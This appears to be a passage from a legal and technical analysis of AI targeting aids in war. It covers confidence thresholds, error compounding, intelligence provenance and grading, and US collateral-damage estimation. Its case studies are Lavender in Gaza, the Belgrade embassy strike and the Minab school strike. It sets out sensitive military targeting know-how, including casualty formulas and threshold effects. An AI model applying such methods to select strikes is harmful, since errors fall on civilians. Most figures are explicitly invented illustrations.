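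A force can estimate its aid's accuracy by testing it in exercises, inspecting buildings in territory it later captures, or having analysts recheck a random sample of flags using other intelligence. The last method takes the fewest resources, but it measures agreement with the analysts, who may share the aid's errors. A display should therefore distinguish "right in 90% of cases that troops later inspected" from "analysts agreed in 90% of cases".

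Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first possible precaution, because without it a force cannot judge whether other precautions are worth taking. If two flags in ten are wrong, a change that halves the errors spares ten civilians or civilian objects for every hundred flags. If one flag in a hundred is wrong, the same change spares one for every two hundred. He takes "feasible" to mean weighing this humanitarian benefit against military disadvantages such as delay. A force that has never measured its errors is therefore poorly placed to claim that a further check was not worth the time.

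### How errors build up

A flag results from several earlier decisions, any of which can be wrong. Wolf divides these decisions into stages as a framework for analysis, not as a description of how any particular military works.

| Stage | What happens | A possible error with a building |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Lawyers and commanders decide which kinds of building are lawful targets | They count every office of the governing party as military |
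| Choice of method | The force decides whether analysts, an aid or both will sort the buildings | It picks a faster method that makes more mistakes |
| Choice of features | Designers or the model select the signs of a military building | Rooftop antennas and heavy traffic also fit a bus company |
| Classification | The aid applies those signs, and a person accepts or rejects the result | The aid takes a water pipe for an antenna and nobody notices |
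| Identification and location | The force finds the chosen target and confirms that it has the right one | The coordinates belong to the house next door |

What a score can mean depends most on the choice of features. A building is a lawful target because, for instance, a headquarters staff is directing troops from it. Wolf calls such facts "legally determinative". An aid can seldom observe them directly, so it relies on proxies, which are signs that tend to accompany them. A soldier's uniform is a very good proxy for membership of an army. Where fighters wear no uniform, an aid has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of belonging to the armed group, someone who shows nine has a 75% or 80% probability, and someone who shows eight has a 70% probability. One contrary sign can reduce a high probability to almost zero.

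The last stage, identification, is easily confused with classification, the stage before it. Classification means determining what a building is used for, while identification means checking that it is the intended building. Identification failed in the strike on the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, and at Chora the air controller's "positive identification" covered only this stage. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, since otherwise a force could choose a target carefully and then lawfully bomb the wrong place through carelessness.

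When the target is a person, a force often has to find them after classifying them, and the errors from each stage compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of flagged men belong to the armed group, 95% of tracked phones are still with their owners, and the software identifies the house a phone is in correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that everything is right is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Nearly one strike in five would go wrong, but the score from the classification stage would still be 0.90.

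This multiplication leaves out mistakes about what legally counts as a military objective. If a force wrongly treats all party offices as military objectives, an aid that identifies party offices perfectly will score close to 1, but nearly all its flags will be legally wrong. Accuracy tests cannot reveal this error, because the testers would mark those flags as correct.

The person who reviews a flag is meant to catch the remaining errors, and Wolf describes two ways to do so. The reviewer can do a plausibility check, looking at some of the underlying data and asking whether the result seems right, or apply a sign that the aid has not already used. Either can help a great deal. If analysts in the invented town rejected nine in ten of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, about 61% of the remaining flags would be right, up from 14%. That is still far from 94%, and it depends on a reviewer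 who rarely makes mistakes, which would be hard for someone checking 1,376 buildings.

### A movable threshold

An aid that scores every building must also have a threshold, the score above which it flags one. Raising the threshold gives fewer wrong flags and more missed targets. With invented figures for the same aid in the same town, the effect might look like this:

| Threshold | Military buildings flagged | Civilian buildings flagged | Share of flags that are right | Military buildings missed |
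|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 188 | 1,188 | 14% | 12 |
| 0.97 | 160 | 198 | 45% | 40 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 83% | 100 |

The building in the example has a confidence score of 0.94, so it appears on the list only if somebody set the threshold lower than that. If the threshold had been 0.97, the commander would not have heard of the building.

The most detailed public account of a moving threshold concerns Lavender, an Israeli software system. Yuval Abraham published it in April 2024 in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, and there is a copy in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. The army decided where to set the threshold. One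 senior officer, under pressure to supply more targets, said that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times, he said, a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

The sources also said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. After that, the sources said, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds.

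If the report is accurate, that 90% is the share of flags that were right, which is the figure a commander most needs. Applied to all 37,000 people, it would mean about 3,700 wrong flags. That is about 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so someone could have truthfully described the same performance as wrongly flagging fewer than two people in a thousand. The 90% also applies to the threshold in use when the checkers drew their sample, and a lower threshold would probably have produced a larger share of wrong flags. Checking that a target was a man could reveal that the system had flagged a woman, but not that a flagged man was a civilian.

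The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with Lavender's training team said that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, some of the 90% were civilians, and the accuracy figure would leave out these errors of legal qualification.

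The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement on its use of data technologies, the IDF calls it "completely false" that its tools autonomously select targets or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. In a response to the Guardian, the military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database and said analysts must examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the military as also saying that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which would make a list of suspected members a list of potential targets.

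Abraham also obtained evidence that does not depend on the anonymous officers. In footage of a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the broadest form of the denial. But he was describing a system used in 2021, and the lecture cannot show how officers used Lavender after October 2023. The reported error rate, the lowered threshold and the 20-second checks still rest on Abraham's sources, and Wolf uses the report as an illustration without assuming that it is true.

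Whoever is right about Lavender, somebody has to choose the threshold for any aid of this kind. A developer may leave a default in place, or a data team may adjust it to keep the list at a manageable length. Wolf assigns the choice to a commander, who must weigh civilians wrongly flagged against targets missed. This seems right, because the threshold sets how much danger to civilians the force will accept to find one more target. That decision belongs with an officer who has the authority and legal advice to make it, and pressure for a longer list is a poor reason to change the threshold.

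The officer who approves a strike should also see the threshold, the date it last changed, and the share of flags that proved right at that setting. A score of 0.94 is well above a threshold of 0.80 but barely above one of 0.93. If the threshold was 0.97 last week, the building is on today's list because the force lowered the threshold, even if nothing about the building has changed. An approver who doesn't know this may mistake a longer list for a sign of more enemy activity.

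### How much certainty the law requires

Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt requires commanders to treat a person or building as civilian. On a literal reading, any doubt would be enough, and hardly any attack could go ahead.

Arthur van Coller, a law professor writing for the Lieber Institute, says the negotiating states replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on doubt about persons to make it easier for soldiers to understand. Most states' manuals stay close to the treaty's wording, but the United Kingdom's applies the rule only when there is "substantial doubt". Nigeria suggests that soldiers resolve doubt about an object by stopping and searching it.

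Armed forces give their troops more usable wording in rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch (2026) defines as directives on when, where, how and against whom they may use force. According to Just Security, the short cards that soldiers carry are drawn from much longer rules in an operations order. American cards in the 2003 invasion of Iraq required "positive identification" before an attack, defined as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. This standard requires more than a guess but less than proof. It sets no numerical threshold, and a government can tighten or loosen it within the law, so it cannot settle what the law requires.

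The United States reopened the argument in July 2023 by adding the presumption of civilian status to its Law of War Manual, after members of Congress pressed for a change. In the 2015 edition, the Department of Defense had denied that customary law contained any such presumption. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, now describes the presumption as a legal duty. According to a footnote in the manual, readers should not import the rules of evidence that courts use.

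Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a lawyer who tells a commander to presume civilian status must be able to explain how much certainty will overcome the presumption. In his second article there, he finds that the revised manual offers no such standard, and he suspects that the new wording adds little to the older duty to act in good faith on the available information. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, sees a significant change in legal interpretation that creates confusion about how to carry it out.

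Supporters answer that the revision describes what careful forces already do. Van Coller reports the view of Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of targeting law, that commanders have a positive duty to conclude that a target is a military objective, but that some uncertainty need not prevent an attack. This reading of the rule is sensible because it puts the burden on the attacker and explains why a lack of evidence that a building is civilian is not enough to justify an attack. A commander must still decide whether a confidence score of 0.94 is high enough.

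Armed forces could address doubt about a target by setting a minimum level of certainty for an attack. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that AI is already pushing them to do this, because software needs an exact value where the treaty has only the word "doubt". He gives 80% certainty as an example and puts the lowest defensible value at 50%, below which a target is more likely to be civilian than not. The figure could vary with the type of target and the expected harm to civilians. Publishing it would let lawyers give consistent advice and let investigators check whether a force kept to its own standard. An aid with a threshold already applies a number, so refusing to discuss one leaves the choice to whoever configures the software.

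Van Coller thinks a fixed, quantifiable threshold is unrealistic because information in war is often scarce and unreliable, especially about people. He would instead tell soldiers to treat a doubtful person or object as civilian until a good-faith assessment removes or reduces the doubt. A legal threshold of 80% would also make sense only for a calibrated probability that accounted for the local base rate. If the threshold were applied to a raw score, the flagged building would pass at 0.94 even though its real chance of being military was 14%.

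Officers can also come to treat a score as permission to attack. If a force attacked 1,000 buildings, each with an 80% chance of being military, it should expect about 200 to be civilian. One of Abraham's sources described this way of thinking about Lavender. Officers did not know whether the machine was right about a given person, he said, but "you know that statistically it's fine". But the duty to verify applies to each attack and does not end when the probability reaches a set level. If an analyst could rule out a mistake by looking at recent video for two minutes, and there is time, the commander must ask for that check at 95% as well as at 60%.

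A numerical threshold is therefore easier to defend as a minimum than as sufficient grounds for attack. A force could lawfully forbid attacks when the calibrated probability is below some figure, provided that commanders still made every feasible check when it was higher. In the invented town, even Vestner's 50% threshold would rule out an attack based on the aid's flag alone. With the better aid, whose false-positive rate is 0.1%, a flag has a 90% chance of being right, which also exceeds his 80% threshold. About 20 of its 208 flags would still mark civilian buildings, and if an analyst could check all 208 before any strike, the commander would have to order that check.

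## Where the information came from and how old it is

The building in the invented town has about a 14% chance of being military if the aid's flag is the only evidence. The screen may also show other evidence, such as a drone image, an informant's report or a message from an ally. How much each item should raise the 14% depends on its provenance, meaning where and when it originated, who handled it, and whether it is independent of the other items.

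For the flagged building, a provenance display might look like this, with every entry invented:

| | Drone image | Informant's report | Ally's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | Aerial photograph | Person living nearby | Allied intelligence service |
| Reliability grade | B2 | C3 | B2 |
| Collected | 06:10 today | Three days ago | Three days ago |
| Last check | None | None | Yesterday, against the informant's report |
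| Processing | Software marked two rooftop antennas | Machine translation, then an AI summary | Summary by the ally |
| Depends on | Same antennas as the aid's flag | No other item | Probably the same informant |

The bottom row lets the commander see that the case rests on what one person said three days ago and on antennas that the aid has already counted. Without that row, three items seem to support the flag.

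The display needs separate dates for collection and checking because an analyst can approve an old photograph again today without learning anything new. The processing row matters because translating or summarizing a source can change its meaning. If the informant said that officers "used to meet" in the building and the AI summary puts the meetings in the present, the commander needs a way to open the original.

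A useful display would mark an item as out of date according to how quickly that kind of fact changes. A headquarters staff can leave a house in an hour, while a school usually stays where it is for years. At Chora, sightings of fighters on the move were too old within a day.

### Grades that intelligence officers already use

Intelligence officers have recorded most of this for decades. Under NATO's system, often called the Admiralty code, an officer grades each report's source with a letter and its content with a number.

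| Letter | The source | Number | The report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The informant's C3 means a fairly reliable source and a possibly true report. Officers grade source and report separately because a reliable source can pass on a rumour and an unreliable one can be right. An F means the officer has no basis for judging the source's reliability, as with a new informant. Software that converted the letters to a scale from 1 to 6 would mistakenly rank a new informant below a source with a record of being wrong. A grade of 1 requires the confirming sources to be independent, and the officer may not know whether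 they are.

American analysts work under two directives from the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for analysis. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumption, and consider alternatives. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires analysts to cite the reports they used, so that a reader can trace a judgment back to them, and to describe what affects a source's quality. That can include the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and possible deception.

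These directives govern written analysis, and a force could argue that a ranked list on a screen falls outside them. That would be a strange result, because an analyst's two-page paper would have to describe its sources while a recommendation to bomb a building would not. Having standards also doesn't ensure that analysts follow them. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, notes that Congress has ordered five years of annual training in Directive 203, presumably because analysts were not applying it well enough.

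Voss, a former US Air Force intelligence officer still in the reserve, connects these professional habits to the law. Lawyers have written a great deal about how certain a commander must be before attacking, but much less about how intelligence produces that certainty. Voss quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 57, which is influential but not binding. Under it, planners may rely on what others tell them, but even slight doubt obliges them to call for more information, and their evaluation of it "must include a serious check of its accuracy". It is hard to see how anyone could seriously check a report without knowing its date or origin.

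Knowing the type of source also helps the commander decide what to ask for next. A photograph records one moment and cannot show the inside of a building. An intercepted call reveals at best what the speaker believed. Voss suggests that a commander with a blurry image might ask whether anyone has picked up military radar signals from the same coordinates. Analysts also need to be reminded of these limits, because people tend to either fully accept or fully reject evidence of uncertain accuracy. If an aid takes in a C3 report but displays only its own score, later users cannot see that uncertainty.

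### Two reports from one informant

Suppose there are two reports that officers are working in the flagged building. Each is eight times as likely to arrive if the building is military as if it is civilian. For example, such a report might arrive for 80% of military buildings and, through error or rumour, for 10% of civilian ones.

The evidence is easiest to combine using odds, the number of military buildings for each civilian one. The aid flagged 188 military and 1,188 civilian buildings in the town, so the odds start at 188 ÷ 1,188, or 0.158. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, here 8. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

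| Evidence | Odds | Military buildings left | Civilian buildings left | Chance of being military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 0.158 | 188 | 1,188 | 14% |
| Flag and one report | 0.158 × 8 = 1.27 | 150 | 119 | 56% |
| Flag and two independent reports | 0.158 × 8 × 8 = 10.1 | 120 | 12 | 91% |
| Flag and two reports repeating one source | 0.158 × 8 × 1 = 1.27 | 150 | 119 | 56% |

If the second report only repeats the first, it would have arrived whether the building was military or civilian, so it leaves the odds unchanged. An aid that counted it as new evidence would show 91% for buildings of which 44 out of 100 are civilian. Counting a third report that repeated the first would raise the figure to nearly 99%, although there would be no more evidence.

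Many real cases lie in between. Two informants may have separate views of the street but drink in the same café and hear the same gossip. Suppose that, given the first report, the second is only twice as likely if the building is military as if it is not. The probability that the building is military is then 72%. Nobody can work out that ratio precisely, but an analyst who knows how the informants are connected can at least say that 91% is too high.

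The new evidence must also be independent of the flag. If the aid flagged the building because of its antennas, a photograph of the same antennas leaves the probability at 14%.

The words used for these figures can also mislead. Voss points out that "likely" under Directive 203 includes events with a 55% chance. An analyst could correctly call the building "likely" military based on one informant, and an officer who heard the word might assume a probability much closer to 91%.

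One intercepted call can enter a targeting aid as a recording, a translation, a summary and a sentence in an ally's report. Each has a different date and format, so it is hard to tell that they all come from the same call. To count the call only once, the aid has to keep every version linked to the original through each step.

### The Chinese Embassy in Belgrade

The circular check before the bombing of the Chinese Embassy on 7 May 1999 was a case of counting one source twice.

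According to the official American account, which Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave the Chinese government that June, the officer who made the original error had the right street address for the procurement agency, Bulevar Umetnosti 2. The officer looked for it on three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997. None showed the agency's headquarters or the embassy's current site, so the officer estimated the agency's location and chose the embassy's by mistake.

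A second set of records should have exposed the mistake, but several military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy's old address. The embassy had moved to that part of the city in 1996, and American officials had since visited it there. Nobody had updated any of the databases after the move, so their agreement was very weak evidence that the address was correct.

A line reading "position estimated from street addresses, not confirmed" would have given reviewers a reason to question the coordinates. It would also have supported the intelligence officer who doubted the location, but whose warning never reached the managers able to stop the strike. The date on the embassy's entry would have helped less, because no reviewer was looking for an embassy and an entry for a building across the city would not have come up.

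### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The best-supported count of the dead comes from Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, which identifies 157 people by name: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

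*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Public information about the cause therefore comes mostly from officials and unnamed sources who spoke to reporters. Two officials told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary inquiry had found American forces responsible. One called the strike a "targeting error" in which the school was mistaken for part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and said that another defence agency had supplied long outdated coordinates.

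The building had once been part of that base. It had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a public website with dozens of photographs of its pupils.

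At least one American analyst noticed that the site appeared to have become a school and recorded this in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Other reviews followed, but nobody corrected the database. Two dozen members of the U.S. Senate (2026) summarised these press reports in a letter demanding the full investigation. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that officials had kept revalidating the school as a military target. Each revalidation would have made the entry look more current, even if the evidence behind it was no newer.

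The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. The database's automated replacement is years late. The same article cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the entrances and play area were already there. Old imagery would then explain only part of the mistake, because somebody also had to look at the images and ask whether the building was still a barracks.

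Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly cites sources who said reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label without comparing current images with older ones. Nobody may have asked for newer images because, as Voss explains, commanders' priorities for collecting intelligence rarely include civilian objects. Information about those objects is therefore likely to become outdated first.

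Most troubling, commanders could reportedly see how old the intelligence was. Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated warnings to verify the information again.

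If these accounts are right, a date on the screen would not have saved the school unless the warning also held up the targeting process. An aid could, for example, refuse to pass on a target whose evidence had expired until somebody checked it or signed a reason for going ahead. The 2019 note would still not have appeared, because a display can show only the records its builders have connected to it. A search of public maps and websites, which The Decoder mentions as a possible automated check, might have found the school without the note.

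Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The published facts strongly support that view. The building could not move, the senators say planning took weeks, and anyone could have found the website online. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, adds in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that nothing suggests the building was in military use at the time. If commanders did override the warnings, they also cannot argue in their defence that the system failed to inform them. Whether any of them committed a crime is a separate question that depends on what each one knew.

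AI's role is much less clear. American forces used the Maven Smart System in the opening attack, which struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No published finding establishes that Maven or Claude selected the school, ranked it, or summarised the evidence about it. The military label was years older than the war, and according to Kaine's letter, the school was on a preselected list, so the error can be explained without AI. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, also considers outdated intelligence the more likely cause. O'Connor, however, cites media reports that include over-reliance on AI among the causes.

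Both could be true, since an old database can supply the wrong label while faster software leaves people less time to catch it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing practice "can speed up that type of error". This is plausible, but whether it happened at Minab remains a hypothesis until the Pentagon publishes what happened at each step.

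After American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a senior technology official at the responsible command said that machine learning had helped find the targets. The military has since said that it cannot tell whether particular strikes that year relied on machine learning, according to Airwars. A processing record attached to each target would have shown whether it was used.

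### Secret sources and allies' restrictions

Armed forces have good reasons to conceal where information comes from. A leaked name can get an informant killed, and an enemy who learns that someone is monitoring its radio will stop using it. Allies often restrict who can see the reports they share, and might not reveal the sources even to the recipient. Marijan, who wants states to document decisions well enough for independent review, accepts that sensitive operational information will always need protection.

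A commander seldom needs the source's name, though. The label "Human source, C3, three days old, same origin as the ally's report" identifies nobody, and it is enough to stop the commander from mistaking 56% for 91%. Intelligence services already describe sources this way to readers who may not know the sources' identities. A force can also give each source the same code number in every report, so that the aid can count separate origins without displaying identities.

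Some details need to be less precise to protect the source. If only one outsider was in the building at two in the afternoon, the exact time of the report identifies that person as the source. "Within the past day" would be safer and usually just as useful to the commander.

Independence is harder to establish when an ally controls the source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts relied on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence handled and largely kept away from American officers. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he was a fabricator and had supplied nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants. Analysts also kept using a supporting report from a second source after the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared that source a fabricator, because nobody had withdrawn the report.

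If an ally will not reveal whether two reports came from the same source, the aid should show "independence unknown" and count them as one report. This will sometimes understate the evidence, and a force in a hurry may resent it. A liaison officer whom both services trust with the sources' identities could compare them and report only whether the sources are the same.

An ally's own grade may also be of limited use, because its standards may differ. According to a RAND study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, cited by Voss, the Syrian Democratic Forces probably collected intelligence less rigorously than their American partners. Two years later, American forces carried out a strike at Baghuz, relying partly on the Syrian force's assurance that no civilians were in the area. The strike killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the source. The receiving force should grade such an assurance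 itself and display its own grade beside the ally's.

None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the fact that a building is a school. Restrictions can also keep corrections from the people who need them. Cohen's sources said that the command had "locked down" the interviews about Minab and let only a handful of officers read them, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the findings to avoid another mistake.

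## Expected civilian harm and military advantage

The other figure on the commander's screen is "3 civilian deaths expected", shown without the assumptions behind it. The American armed forces have a public method for making such forecasts, with or without software, and it shows where a figure like 3 can come from.

### How American analysts estimate casualties

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) describes the method in detail. According to Defense Daily, commanders now use a later, classified edition, so current practice may differ.

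Analysts first confirm that someone has positively identified the target, outline it on an image, check that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and find out whether civilians also use it. They then mark the area a weapon's effects could reach and look for homes, schools, parks and other civilian places inside it. If they find any, they move to the next level of assessment and consider a narrower range of weapons.

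| Level | What analysts ask | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of the conventional weapons in the US inventory? | Forces may use almost any of them |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within reach of precision-guided weapons? | Forces may use precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within reach of one particular warhead and fuze? | Forces may use that warhead or one with a shorter reach |
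| 4 | Would the blast damage nearby buildings if the bomb burst underground or inside the target? | Forces may use that warhead with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | Would the expected civilian casualties exceed the limit in the rules of engagement? | The attack needs no special approval on this ground |

Some danger remains outside the marked area. At the first three levels, the area ends where an unprotected person standing on open ground has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, analysts assume that people are indoors, and the area ends where structural damage from the blast falls below 1%.

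Analysts go to level 5 when they cannot keep civilian places out of the marked area, or when civilians use the target itself. For each affected place they calculate:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1.0 for a building in the inner half of the weapon's reach, so analysts count everyone in the affected part as a casualty. It is 0.25 for a building that only the outer half touches. Analysts take the number of people from regional tables of typical occupancy for houses, schools, restaurants and so on, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.

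Suppose that the flagged building in the invented town stands between a house and a workshop. Half of the house, or 2,000 square feet of floor, is in the inner zone. The whole workshop, 3,000 square feet, is in the outer zone. With invented occupancy figures, the worksheet would look like this:

| | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Casualty factor | Casualties, day | Casualties, night |
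|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Workshop | 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 7 | 3 |

A forecast of 3 is therefore correct only for a night attack. The worksheet also counts casualties without separating the dead from the injured. If the aid uses a similar method but labels the result "deaths", its designers have either added a step or mislabelled the figure.

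In 2015, the rules of engagement for an operation set a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate was within the limit for at least one time of day, analysts rated the attack "5 Low" and restricted it to that time. If every estimate exceeded the limit, they rated it "5 High", and it needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless one of them had delegated the decision. If we invent a limit of five for the example, the attack would be rated "5 Low" and restricted to night.

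The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that something like it is needed to force a discussion of what harm is acceptable. The rating could mislead, because "low" meant only that the estimate was within the limit. With a limit of ten, an attack expected to kill or injure ten civilians was rated "low", and somebody still had to decide whether that harm was excessive.

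### People and effects outside the formula

The figure of 3 depends most on how many people are in the house. The assumed night occupancy is six people, three of them in the affected half. If displaced relatives have moved in and 20 people now sleep there, the same formula gives 10. Analysts may replace the standard occupancy figure with one based on surveillance of people's comings and goings, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this refined estimate is valid only while someone keeps the information up to date.

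An estimate also depends on the age of the images that analysts use to find the surrounding buildings. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* told commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 edition, analysts without images from the past 90 days had to present the additional risk to the commander. If the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old, as reported, it was far older than either limit allowed.

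The method leaves out what analysts cannot reliably predict, such as the presence of pedestrians and passing drivers, or secondary explosions from ammunition stored in the target. It also assumes that the weapon works as designed. These choices can make the estimate too low. Others can make it too high, because the occupancy tables draw on typical maximum numbers and analysts round the total up. A commander who sees only an estimate of 3 cannot tell whether it is more likely to be too high or too low.

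Comparing past forecasts of civilian harm with what happened could show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Defense Daily quotes an argument that better calibration would give commanders more freedom to act where estimates are too high and would correct the estimates that are too low. The Pentagon says it already updates the method regularly with analysis of weapons and strikes. Outsiders cannot check how well this works, and a force that undercounts victims will tend to conclude that its forecasts were too high.

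The largest gap is in counting harm that comes later. The formula leaves out patients who die the following week because a clinic has no electricity or clean water. Analysts treat power transmission lines that serve civilians as protected objects, but if they cannot avoid damaging one and nothing else civilian is within reach, the rating is "5 Low". The total does include casualties that specialist agencies forecast from some other indirect dangers, such as flooding and toxic releases.

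Additional Protocol I refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", with no time limit. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that this wording includes indirect and long-term harm. How far ahead a commander must look remains unsettled. But if the aid's map shows that the nearest transformer supplies a clinic, the clinic's loss of power is easy to foresee.

### Three certain deaths or a small chance of thirty

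Even a perfect model could mislead a commander by reducing its forecast to one number. Suppose an attack on the house would kill the three people who are always home, and an attack on a hypothetical community hall would kill everyone inside, which is 30 people one night in ten and nobody on other nights. On a night chosen at random, the expected number of deaths is three for either attack.

| | House | Hall |
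|---|---|---|
| Average deaths | 3 | 0.10 × 30 = 3 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 3 | 0 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Almost none | 90% |
| Deaths in the worst modelled case | 3 | 30 |

An aid that displays averages would show "3" for both the house and the hall. An aid that displays the most likely result would show "3" for the house and "0" for the hall, which is worse because it hides a one-in-ten chance of killing 30 people.

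The two cases require different precautions. If someone watches the hall's entrance that evening, the forecast will change from 3 to either 0 or 30. If this is feasible, the commander has to order it. Watching the house wouldn't change the forecast, because three people are already known to be there. A smaller weapon might spare them, though. A commander who sees only the average doesn't know which precaution to look for.

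Averages are useful for planning a campaign, since a hundred attacks of either kind would kill about 300 people. But the law applies to each attack, and the Protocol does not specify whether "expected" harm means the average, the most likely outcome or the whole range of outcomes a commander can foresee. The last reading is the most sensible, because a reasonable person who knew about the hall would not describe the danger as three deaths.

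Forces need to calibrate a range for expected civilian harm against past attacks, just as they do a confidence score. Dorsey recommends that forces measure the same kinds of harm before and after an attack, which would make this calibration possible. Until a force has calibrated the range, the display should describe it as untested.

### What the commander needs beside the number

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2015 that analysts must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". They also required analysts to note their assumptions when briefing the commander and to keep them in the target's electronic file. Showing only the number "3" on a screen would not have met those requirements, whether an analyst or an aid had produced it.

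For the flagged building, a more useful display might contain these entries, all invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 3 if six people live in the house; 1 to 10 if between two and 20 do |
| Other civilian harm | Up to 10 injured; house destroyed, workshop damaged |
| Conditions | One guided bomb, fuzed to burst inside the target, between 22:00 and 04:00 |
| Occupancy of the house | Standard figure for family homes; last observed 11 days ago |
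| People inside the target | Assumed to be military, so none counted |
| Not modelled | Passers-by, stored ammunition, loss of power to a clinic two streets away |
| Expected advantage | Disrupts the fire of two artillery batteries on the northern road for 6 to 12 hours |
| Basis for the advantage | One informant's report, graded C3, three days old; a reserve post may exist |

The display should also show the commander whether an estimate is a full one or a shortened "field" estimate. Under the 2015 method, aircrew or soldiers directing air strikes could make field estimates when time was short. The Joint Chiefs called this a degraded form of the process, with more risk.

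The last two rows describe the expected military advantage, which a label such as "command post" does not show. Destroying this post might stop the enemy's artillery for half a day. But if the staff can move to a reserve post in ten minutes, the strike might achieve almost nothing, and three deaths would be much harder to justify.

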